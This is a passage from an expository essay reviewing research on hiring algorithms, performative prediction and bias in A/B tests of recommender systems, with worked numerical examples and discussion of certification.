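The main objection is that exploration means experimenting on applicants without their consent. Chien and colleagues warn that random approval in hiring can harm the person approved, for example by leaving them in an insecure job. This is a serious worry about job offers, since someone might leave a secure job for one they soon lose. It is less serious for interviews, which take an afternoon, and the algorithm in this study did not choose at random. An applicant who loses an interview to someone the algorithm is less certain about has a stronger complaint.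 But a firm that never explores also harms people, because some may never get a chance.

A milder version leaves the choice to a recruiter. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype for a widely used hiring platform that also shows recruiters a list of candidates whose rank is uncertain. To measure the uncertainty, they hid random parts of each candidate's profile and recorded how far the candidate moved in the ranking. They compared the usual top 50 out of 1,000 candidates with the top 50 by average rank. Across sixteen job listings, the two lists typically had only about 13 names in common, and for one job they had none. Hiding parts of a profile may exaggerate the uncertainty, but the result suggests that many people miss a shortlist for arbitrary reasons. A focus group participant pointed out that recruiters using the prototype might blame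 the candidate for the model's uncertainty.

Researchers can also look for the missing labels outside the firm. The field experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring* followed applicants into their later careers and found that an AI assessment tool predicted their success in employment substantially better than recruiters did. A firm could use such data to learn about people it rejected. But later employment depends on other employers' decisions, so a prejudice they all share would remain in the data.

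### Exploring by accident

Inconsistent recruiters unintentionally produce data about candidates they would usually reject. If a recruiter never interviews graduates of little-known colleges, an algorithm has no data on how they would do. But if the recruiter interviews a few when in a good mood, and they do well, the algorithm can learn that the recruiter was wrong about the rest. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this, in which an algorithm that learns from biased decisions can reduce the bias if those decisions were inconsistent enough, but otherwise copies the bias or makes it worse.

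Cowgill tested the theory in a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, and in randomly selected cases the algorithm overrode the human screeners' choices. The interviews were double-blind. Candidates whom only the algorithm had picked were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners had picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept and, once at work, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from unconventional candidates, such as people without a referral, an elite degree or previous experience. The gains were greatest among candidates whom recruiters had seldom picked but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

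This is stronger evidence than a replay of old data, because the algorithm's choices led to real interviews and jobs. But it comes from one firm and one occupation, and the company had trained the algorithm before the experiment began, so a version that kept learning might not do as well. The algorithm benefited from the variety in the screeners' decisions. A firm that hands screening over to it will lose that variety, and later versions will have less to learn from unless the firm deliberately interviews some candidates the algorithm would reject.

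The experiment also shows why reading an algorithm's code can mislead an auditor. The model's weights often had the opposite sign from its effects on applicants. An algorithm may mark down inexperienced candidates and still help them if human screeners mark them down even more. For this reason, Cowgill and Tucker (2019) argue in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* that policy should address outcomes rather than a model's inputs or internal workings.

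### Recruiters and an algorithm at Jobindex

At Jobindex, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 the software has started by showing them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can examine or ignore. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way recruiters worked, they calculated what amounts to women's impact ratio.

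| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| The algorithm's top picks, with no human involved | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who examined the recommendations | 0.854 |

The algorithm and recruiters together came closest to parity. Recruiters who examined the algorithm's recommendations chose a more balanced group than its own top picks (0.791 against 0.710 on the same jobs). The candidates they then found through their own searches were more balanced still, at 0.876. The algorithm would fail a certification test with a 0.8 threshold if it were tested alone, but would pass if the test covered the whole process.

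This does not prove that looking at the recommendations made recruiters fairer. They decided when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The ratios also compare the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio even if every recruiter was impartial. Results within individual occupations were mixed, but recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

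The results over time matter most for certification. The ratio for the algorithm's top picks rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.05 over the study, although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this happened because the mix of people in the database had changed. The ratio also rose among the candidates whom recruiters contacted after examining the recommendations, perhaps because the recruiters learned the list's weaknesses. Both changes were improvements, but keeping the model fixed would not have prevented the ratios from getting worse.

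### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied a much larger set of decisions. Their data from pymetrics cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Employers were likely to reject the rest without a human looking at them.

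Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This combined ratio can hide large differences within individual jobs, because a job that favours white applicants can offset one that favours Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined each position separately and counted those where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance.

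By that standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. The vendor had tried to remove such disparities from every model it built. They may have arisen because the people who later applied differed from those in the development data. If so, a fairness test before release would not have been enough.

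The study also looked at people who applied for several jobs. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation, also more than chance would produce. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms.

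A shared vendor links hiring decisions that applicants expect to be separate. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. This makes the problem of selective labels harder to correct. When employers judge independently, a good candidate whom one firm rejects may succeed at another, showing that the rejection was a mistake. This will happen less often if every firm relies on similar models. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful got 52 recommendations. But people would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

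About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers had no data on whom the employers finally hired or how well any applicant would have done the job. The headline figures pool four years of data, so they do not show whether the disparities were growing or shrinking. Under American employment law, an adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal.

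### How recruiters and applicants adapt

People in experiments have often been more compliant than the recruiters at Jobindex, who did not simply accept the algorithm's choices. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that favoured candidates of particular races. Norton (2026) gives the result in the title of a TechRepublic article, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, although the study's abstract describes the participants only as people. Cowgill's screeners also deferred to the algorithm when they knew its judgement. This was sensible because its judgements were better than theirs, but the habit is dangerous when the tool is biased.

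Recruiters who defer to a ranking algorithm also spoil its training data. If they accept nine in ten of its suggestions, its next training set will consist largely of its own choices, recorded as human judgements. A vendor that measures accuracy by how often recruiters agree with the algorithm will see a high score whether the algorithm is good or the recruiters have stopped checking.

An algorithm that closely imitates managers can also weaken a common safeguard, the requirement that a shortlist contain equal numbers of men and women. Suppose that women make up 30% of applicants. To fill the women's half of the shortlist, the algorithm has to accept lower scores from women than from men. About half of the people hired will be women if the manager's criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, but only about 30% if the criteria are the same, because the manager will also rank the extra women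 near the bottom. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, derived this result mathematically, then found the same pattern in simulations with nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. If an algorithm keeps learning from managers' choices, its criteria may become more like theirs. The equal shortlist would then do less each year to raise the share of women hired, though an audit of the shortlist would still show equal numbers.

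Applicants respond to the tools too. In field experiments by Avery and colleagues, AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of completing an application. Survey answers suggested that women expected more bias from human evaluators. The choice of tool therefore changes who applies, creating a sampling loop that a test on last year's applicants would miss.

Applicants can also adapt by using language models, which can rewrite a CV in minutes at almost no cost. Cowgill and Tucker argue that a signal must be hard or expensive to acquire to keep its value, because otherwise people will imitate it. Suppose that 30% of applicants are strong, and that 60% of strong applicants but only 20% of weak ones write a polished CV. Then 56% of the polished CVs come from strong applicants, so rewarding polish helps a tool select them. If language models let 90% of each group submit a polished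 CV, that share falls to 30%, the same as among all applicants, and rewarding polish no longer helps.

A fixed tool would keep rewarding polish and penalise the remaining 10% for no good reason. Retraining the tool on later outcomes would teach it to ignore polish, and applicants would then have a reason to imitate whatever it rewarded next.

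## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

When an employer keeps retraining a screening tool and applicants keep adapting to it, the cycle may continue for years, or it may reach a point where another round of retraining changes nothing. Performative prediction, a part of machine learning theory, studies which of these happens. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a navigation app can send so many drivers down the quickest road that it becomes the slowest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt.

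### The distribution map

The theory uses θ (theta) for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In performative prediction, data come from D(θ), the distribution that arises once an operator deploys a model with parameters θ, whereas textbook machine learning assumes that all data come from one fixed distribution. The function D, called the distribution map, describes how people would respond to every model the operator might release.

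A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model θ predicts a data point z, such as one person's viewing on one day. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own release brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a change to the model alters both the predictions and the behaviour they are compared with. An operator can't simply minimise this risk, since nobody knows D(θ) for a model that nobody has released. Operators instead collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, release it and start again. The theory's name for this is repeated risk minimisation:

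θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an evaluator can check stability by examining one model, but to check optimality they have to know how people would respond to every other model.

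### A feed with one parameter

Suppose a feed has a single parameter, θ, its prediction of how many dieting clips the average teenager will watch in a day. The higher the prediction, the more of these clips the feed shows, and teenagers then watch 2 + 0.5θ of them on average. The loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², where z is the number a teenager watches in a day. The mean minimises the average squared error, so each monthly retraining sets θ to the previous month's average. The table also shows what happens if the slope is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

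| Month | Prediction in use (slope 0.5) | Clips watched (slope 0.5) | Prediction in use (slope 1.2) | Clips watched (slope 1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.28 | 10.74 |

With a slope of 0.5, retraining takes θ from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4, halving the remaining gap each time. When θ is 4, teenagers watch 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 clips, so the next retraining changes nothing and 4 is the stable point. This point is also optimal if the spread around the average doesn't change with θ, because a prediction of 4 is right on average.

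Suppose a certificate limits the average to 3.2 clips. The feed meets this limit for two months but exceeds it permanently from the third, so it is unsafe by the certificate's standard even though it is stable and accurate. An evaluator who tested it in month two would have passed it. Nothing malfunctioned afterwards, and the code, the retraining rule and the teenagers' habits of response did not change.

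With a slope of 1.2, each extra clip in the prediction leads to more than one extra clip watched, and θ grows without limit. In practice something would stop this growth. If the feed cannot show more than ten dieting clips a day, viewing reaches ten in the fourth month and stays there. Ten is then a stable point, so a loop that grew until it reached the feed's limit also passes a test for stability.

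Safety requires a smaller slope than convergence does. For a positive slope b below 1, retraining settles at 2 / (1 − b), which is within the safety limit of 3.2 only if b is at most 0.375. If b is between 0.375 and 1, the feed still settles, but above the limit.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory also assumes people have no memory and respond to each model as if it were the first. Habits usually change more slowly than that. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj added memory to the theory in 2022 by letting the data move only part of the way towards its new level in each round. If teenagers move a fifth of the way each month towards the level given by the formula with slope 0.5, the stable point is still 4. But viewing passes 3.2 in the tenth month instead of the third, so an evaluator could watch this feed for half a year and find no breach.

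### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the model changes by one unit. Earth mover's distance is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

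The smoothness, β, is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Training follows that slope downhill, so a larger β means that a change in the data can affect the model more.

The strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A given pull moves that point less if the loss is shaped like a steep-sided bowl than if it is shaped like a shallow one.

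In the proof, changing the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most εβ and so moves the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and all of them converge to the same model. In the feed example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope, ε, is below 1.

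These requirements exclude many real systems. Neural networks such as X's ranking model do not generally have a loss that is strongly convex in their parameters. People's response must also be gradual, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that it often isn't gradual when an institution acts on a cutoff. Their abstract example fits a school that helps pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out is above a half. Suppose the help always works and everyone drops out without it. If the prediction is 0, the school helps nobody, everyone drops out, and retraining raises the prediction to 1. The school then helps everyone, nobody drops out, and retraining lowers the prediction to 0 again. Retraining never settles, because no single model is stable.

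### Stable models that predict badly

In the feed example, the stable model was also the optimal one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

To see how, suppose instead that teenagers watch four clips on average whatever the feed predicts, but heavier promotion makes some of them binge and others leave, so the standard deviation equals the prediction, θ. Retraining settles on the average, 4, where the mean squared error is 4² = 16. A prediction of 2 would be too low by 2 on average but would halve the error to 2² + 2² = 8. Retraining never reaches 2 because each round treats the current spread as fixed.

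Retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes a case in which this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range that satisfies the convergence condition. The following example has the same structure. A music service promotes θ new artists a week, listeners' demand for new artists is 0.75θ, and the service's payoff is demand × θ − θ²/2. When it promotes four artists, demand is 3 and the payoff is 12 − 8 = 4. If demand stayed at 3, promoting three artists would yield 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so the service cuts back to three. But demand then falls to 2.25, and so does the payoff. Each later retraining also looks like an improvement at current demand but lowers the payoff once demand adjusts. The service converges to promoting nobody and earning nothing, the lowest payoff possible under this formula.

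This is a worst case. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, the stable model closely approximates the optimal one. But even an optimal model is optimal only for the loss its operator chose. In the first version of the feed, the most accurate prediction was the one paired with four clips a day.

### Convergence of the average

When εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be extremely hard even if one exists. According to Farina and Perdomo, a 2026 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by setting a weaker requirement and considering a mixture, in which the operator keeps every model it has trained and picks one at random for each prediction.

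Farina and Perdomo's result applies to any learning method with sublinear regret. Regret is the operator's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss that the best single model, picked with hindsight, would have had on the same data. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Retraining on all the data collected so far has sublinear regret if the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for any method with sublinear regret, the mixture of all T models is performatively stable to within the average regret, on average over the random samples. They assume that the loss is bounded, but they assume nothing about how people respond.

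Neither the latest model nor people's behaviour has to converge, and behaviour can keep changing even when the predictions settle. Suppose the school in the earlier example retrains on every past year's results instead of only the latest year's. Starting from 0, its predictions run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching a half. But the school helps pupils only when the prediction is above a half, which happens every second year, and in the other years everyone drops out. Outcomes therefore swing between the two extremes forever, and a safety limit that applied to each year would be broken every other year.

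Farina and Perdomo say their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true in the sense that the operator would have no reason to prefer any single model to the mixture on the data the mixture produced. But the outcome can still be high, because the feed stuck at its ceiling of ten clips a day satisfies the same definition.

The theorem extends to people with memory, again without assumptions about how they respond. In this setting, it compares the operator's average loss over all rounds so far with that of the best fixed model on the same data. The data may never settle, so the guarantee gives a certifier no end point to compare with a limit.

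### Which signals retraining keeps

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps an assumption about how people respond and asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is strong. He divides the average outcome into a part that depends on the model's prediction and a stable signal that does not, such as the quality of a video. In the feed, the stable signal is 2 and the feedback strength is the slope, b.

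Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which engineers call regularisation. If the penalty has strength δ, the update becomes

next prediction = (stable signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

Repeated retraining with a penalty δ converges whenever the slope b is positive and below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it settle for any positive slope. With a slope of 1.2 and a penalty of 1, the feed's prediction settles at 2.5 clips a day instead of growing without limit. Teenagers, however, then watch 2 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 5 clips a day, twice the prediction. An operator who reported the prediction would appear to meet the limit of 3.2, although actual viewing was well above it. Reducing viewing to 3.2 would require a penalty of 2.2.

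Hardt claims that retraining preserves the ranking of items by their stable signal, but not that the predicted numbers are correct. He argues that even if a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality. Under one of his bounds, which applies when the operator rescales the predictions after each round, the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so removing 90% of it could take 22 rounds.

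The claim about rankings also requires the feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose a dieting clip has a stable signal of 2 and a feedback strength of 0.6, while a cookery clip has a stronger signal of 3 but a feedback strength of only 0.2. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula gives the dieting clip 2 / 0.4 = 5 and the cookery clip 3 / 0.8 = 3.75, so the dieting clip ranks first because promotion works better on it. With a penalty of 1, the scores become 1.43 and 1.67, and the cookery clip ranks first, as its stronger stable signal implies it should. The proof also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, which isn't true of a feed that stops showing some items. A stable signal may also be harmful, if it reflects some teenagers' persistent appetite for dieting clips.

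### When rejected applicants have no labels

All the results so far assume that the operator learns everyone's outcome, but hiring data have selective labels: an employer learns outcomes only for the people it hires. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can end up as far from the stable model as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

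The proof uses a small example that translates easily to hiring. Nine in ten applicants come from college A and the rest from college B, and all of them would succeed in the job. The model has one parameter, which is never negative, and raising it increases B's scores and lowers A's. If the employer knew how every applicant would do, retraining would set the parameter to zero and treat the colleges alike. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the employer hires only from B and so sees successes only from B, and retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum, where it stays.

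This process converges, but to a model that rejects 90% of the good applicants. An evaluator who retrained the model on its own hiring records would get the same model back, so it would pass the test for stability. The test is valid only with labels for the people the employer rejected.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. It gives each rejected person a range for their chance of success and assumes roughly the worst loss within that range. Suppose that retraining with complete data would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η each round, and that cautious retraining produces a model at most κ away from the one complete data would give. The model then ends up within κ / (1 − η) of the stable one. If κ is 0.1, that distance is 0.2 when η is 0.5 but 1.0 when η is 0.9, so the guarantee is weaker when feedback is stronger. The researchers do not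 prove that cautious retraining converges, so the model might keep moving within that distance.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. It came closer to the stable model than retraining on accepted applicants alone or the other methods they tried. But the ranges depend on a figure for how sharply the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn this figure from accepted applicants alone. In the main experiments the researchers knew it because they had built the simulation, and in another they estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random. When they used half the true figure, the model came even closer to the stable one (a distance of 0.159 instead of 0.212), although the guarantee no longer held. A certifier could easily mistake such a result for proof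 that the assumption was sound.

### Measuring how strongly people respond

A certifier needs to know the sensitivity, ε, of a live feed or hiring tool to apply the convergence condition to it. The 2026 papers give no measured value. Valdrighi and colleagues simulate the response, and Farina and Perdomo do not use ε. In *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) say ε is challenging to measure directly and propose comparing one model's prediction errors on data collected under two different models instead. An operator can calculate this from its own records, but the comparison could miss a harm that the model predicts correctly, such as teenagers watching more dieting clips.

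Some evidence comes from a deployed system. Farina and Perdomo cite work by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues on Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which schools assign extra help. This is a real response to a prediction, but it describes what happens at one cutoff, not how much the data would change if the state replaced its model.

Hardt estimates feedback from two rounds of retraining by dividing the second change in the model by the first. The feed's parameter went from 0 to 2 and then to 3, so b is (3 − 2) / (2 − 0) = 0.5 and the stable point is 4. An evaluator who did this calculation at the end of month two would have predicted the breach in month three. However, the estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If such error had made the second month's average 2.75 instead of 3, the estimate of b would have been 0.375, and the feed would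 have appeared to settle exactly at the limit.

The method also fails if anything else changes between rounds, as Hardt shows. Suppose the true slope is only 0.25, but a fashion for dieting raises the baseline from 2 to 2.5 in the second month. Teenagers then watch 2.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 3 clips, the same as before, so the calculation still gives a slope of 0.5. The Jobindex study found this kind of drift in real data.

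Better data would not remove every difficulty, because ε is an upper bound on the response to any change of model. Comparing two models can show that ε is at least a certain size, but it cannot rule out a stronger response to an untested third model. A certifier who uses the convergence condition therefore relies partly on an assumption about untested models, and the certificate should state that assumption.

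A rough estimate can still be of some use to a certifier. If experiments put the feed's slope somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, unlimited retraining would settle at between 2.9 and 5 clips a day, so a certifier could not justify certifying it against a limit of 3.2. If the operator stopped retraining at θ = 2, however, teenagers would watch between 2.6 and 3.2 clips. The certifier could approve that model, with no margin, for as long as the baseline stayed at 2, but would have to judge the next update separately.

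## Measuring the effects of a system that keeps changing

The usual way to measure how strongly people respond to a feed is a randomised experiment, which engineers call an A/B test. The platform gives a new version to some users chosen at random, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the average outcomes of the two groups, called arms. Random selection makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow, so a large gap in outcomes is very probably an effect of the new version.

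### What an A/B test estimates

A certifier wants to know the effect of full deployment: the average outcome if everyone had the new version, minus the average if everyone kept the old one. An A/B test estimates something else, because both groups use a platform on which most people still have the old version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the error as

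bias(ρ) = τ(ρ) − τ*

where τ* is the effect of full deployment and τ(ρ) is the difference the test finds when a share ρ of users has the new version. The bias is zero if nobody's outcome depends on which version other people have. If it does depend on that, the experiment has interference.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them get software that improves their CVs. Of the 500 with the software, 60 (12%) get jobs, compared with 40 (8%) of the other 500. The test shows a gain of four percentage points. But giving everyone the software would not change the overall hiring rate, because there would still be only 100 jobs.

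Interference can also hide an effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Facebook let Americans announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The people who saw this cast 60,000 extra votes as a direct result, and their friends cast another 280,000, so the total effect was more than five times the direct effect.

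### Arms that train on each other's data

Users in an A/B test can affect each other through a shared model. Platforms commonly retrain on one pooled log, so clicks from each arm of the test also train the model that serves the other. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) shows that if the test arm has a share p of the users, it supplies a share p of the pooled data and the control arm supplies the rest. In a 1% test, the new version therefore runs on a model that gets 99% of its recent data from people using the old version.

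The dieting feed from the previous section illustrates this. Under the old ranking rule, teenagers watch 2 + 0.5θ clips a day, where θ is the model's prediction, and with retraining the prediction settles at 4. Suppose a new rule promotes the clips harder, so that teenagers watch 3 + 0.5θ. The prediction would settle at 6 if everyone had the new rule, but in a 1% test, the shared prediction settles at only 4.02.

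| Design | Clips watched, old rule | Clips watched, new rule | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% test, pooled data | 4.01 | 5.01 | 1 |
| 50% test, pooled data | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Each rule deployed to everyone | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The test measures an increase of one clip a day, but full deployment would add two. The second extra clip comes from feedback, which the test misses because 1% of users are too few to change the prediction much. If the safety limit were 5.2 clips, the new rule would pass the 1% test and then exceed the limit after full deployment.

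Enlarging the test arm does not fix the estimate. With half the users in each arm, the difference is still one clip, because both arms use the same prediction and viewing rises in both together. The control arm's rise from 4 to 4.5 clips is a warning sign, because nobody changed that arm's ranking rule.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of leaked training data on a large commercial recommender. The company had randomly assigned whole countries to a version that promoted recently published content. In the countries that kept the old version, people whose tastes overlapped with those of viewers in the treated countries also watched more new content. Leaked training data would produce this pattern, though the researchers say their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

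One remedy is to train each arm's model only on that arm's data, but each model then has less data to learn from. In the dieting example this remedy gives the right answer, a difference of two clips, only because the example ignores the effect of having less data. Si simulated a video platform and measured the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos. With 20% of users in the test arm, separating the data produced an error of −0.019, about as large as the error from pooling (0.017) and in the opposite direction.

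Separate data can also produce false alarms. Si simulated tests in which both arms used the same algorithm, so any difference was due to chance. A sound statistical test would find a difference in about 5% of such runs. The actual rate was 4% with pooled data and 94% with separate data. The two models had diverged by chance, and the usual formula for the margin of error accounts for differences between users but not between models. Si's remedy pools the data but gives more weight to examples that the arm's own algorithm would probably have produced. It had the least bias overall but still produced false alarms in 45% of runs.

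In *BAFF* (September 2026), Oh, Youn and colleagues tested these remedies on a live advertising system that bids for space on other companies' pages. They first gave one model all the traffic for two days, to get a reference version that no other model had influenced. They then mixed its traffic with another model's for two days, trained new versions on the resulting data in different ways, and ran all the versions side by side for three days. The reference version paid 19.58 per click in local currency. A version trained on pooled data paid 9.73, and one trained on separate data paid 10.74. A version that dropped the other model's data wherever that model had bid more came closest to the reference, at 20.02.

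If these figures are right, shared training halved the apparent cost of a click. But the test covered one advertiser, and the 95% intervals are wide (13.33 to 32.16 for the reference version and 5.95 to 20.08 for the pooled one). The test is therefore better evidence that researchers can measure this bias on a live system than it is of the bias's size.

### When the wrong algorithm wins

A company choosing between two algorithms may not mind if a test gets the size of the effect wrong, as long as the company still picks the better one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, showed that whether pooled data would lead the company to pick the worse one depends on how much each algorithm explores.

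An algorithm that never explores can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses then grow in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, it learns which options are good without exploring itself. Its total losses then stay below a fixed amount, while the exploring algorithm's losses keep growing slowly. A test that compares the two while they share data therefore ranks the non-exploring algorithm higher, even though it would do far worse alone. The test still identifies the better algorithm when the other one is worse because it explores too much.

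An employer could make this mistake when comparing the exploring hiring algorithm described earlier with a conventional one. The exploring algorithm would use interviews on unfamiliar candidates, and the conventional one would learn from the results. The conventional algorithm would then look better on hiring rates, so the employer would adopt it and lose the interviews it had been learning from.

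Li and colleagues suggest a check that uses the gradual launch most platforms already carry out. The operator sends more and more traffic to the algorithm that appeared to win the test and watches the average outcome over all users. If that average gets worse as the algorithm's share of traffic grows, the algorithm was probably the wrong choice.

### Creators and employers who wait

Some effects cannot appear in a small test because the people who would cause them have no reason to act yet. A video maker won't change style for a ranking rule that reaches 1% of viewers. At the games platform Roblox, where Zheng and Zhao work, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect in two launches, but the company's measures improved after each one. Zheng and Zhao think creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and the algorithm then promoted the ones that did well.

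They give no figures, and a comparison of results before and after a launch can reflect the effect of a school holiday as easily as that of a redesign. The mechanism is still plausible, though, and it is more worrying for measurements of harm than of profit. Publishers felt pressure to make divisive posts only after Facebook's 2018 ranking change had reached everyone. Testing that change on 1% of users could have measured how they reacted to existing posts, but not to those publishers wrote later.

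Hiring has the same problem. Few applicants will rewrite their CVs for a tool that one employer in a hundred uses, and employers may not reword their adverts until they see who the tool sends them. A certifier who ran a trial at a few firms would learn how the tool treats people who haven't adapted to it.

In a switchback experiment, a platform avoids small test arms by switching everybody back and forth between versions, say every week. This suits effects that fade quickly, such as effects on taxi waiting times. On a recommender, the new version's data still influence the model after the switch back, and people keep any habits they have formed. Creators are also unlikely to adapt to a rule that lasts a week.

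### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and academic researchers ran the best-known experiments on feeds during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports one that moved consenting users from the normal ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The three-month study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

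People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less abuse on Facebook. Their political attitudes, hostility towards the other party and knowledge of politics did not change detectably. In related trials, removing posts that friends had reshared, or cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also had no significant effect on polarisation.

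In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science*, which had published the study, that Facebook had changed its algorithm during the experiment. After the election, the company introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that misinformation's share of views fell by at least 24%. The measures affected the control group, whose feed was supposed to represent the normal algorithm.

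A change like this can reverse a trial's conclusion. Suppose the normal algorithm shows 12 misleading posts in every thousand and a chronological feed shows 10. Researchers running a trial in an ordinary month would conclude that the algorithm adds misinformation. If emergency measures cut the algorithm's figure by a quarter, to 9, the same trial would lead them to conclude that the algorithm reduces it.

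Guess and colleagues published a reply. There is a good defence of their comparison. People were assigned to feeds at random, and both groups lived through the same election, so the result is valid for the algorithm Facebook was running in those weeks. But many readers took it as a finding about Facebook's algorithm in general, and the emergency measures make that reading unsafe. The measures may also have hidden an effect of misinformation on attitudes, if there is one. A certifier who relies on such an experiment needs a dated record of every change the operator made during it.

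### Two experiments on X

Researchers have since run feed experiments on X without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes one with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. Feelings toward the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up.

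Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that this trial found a stronger effect than Meta's because it changed the relevant content directly. But the researchers could reorder only posts that X had already selected, so they measured the effect of hostile posts rather than the effect of X's algorithm.

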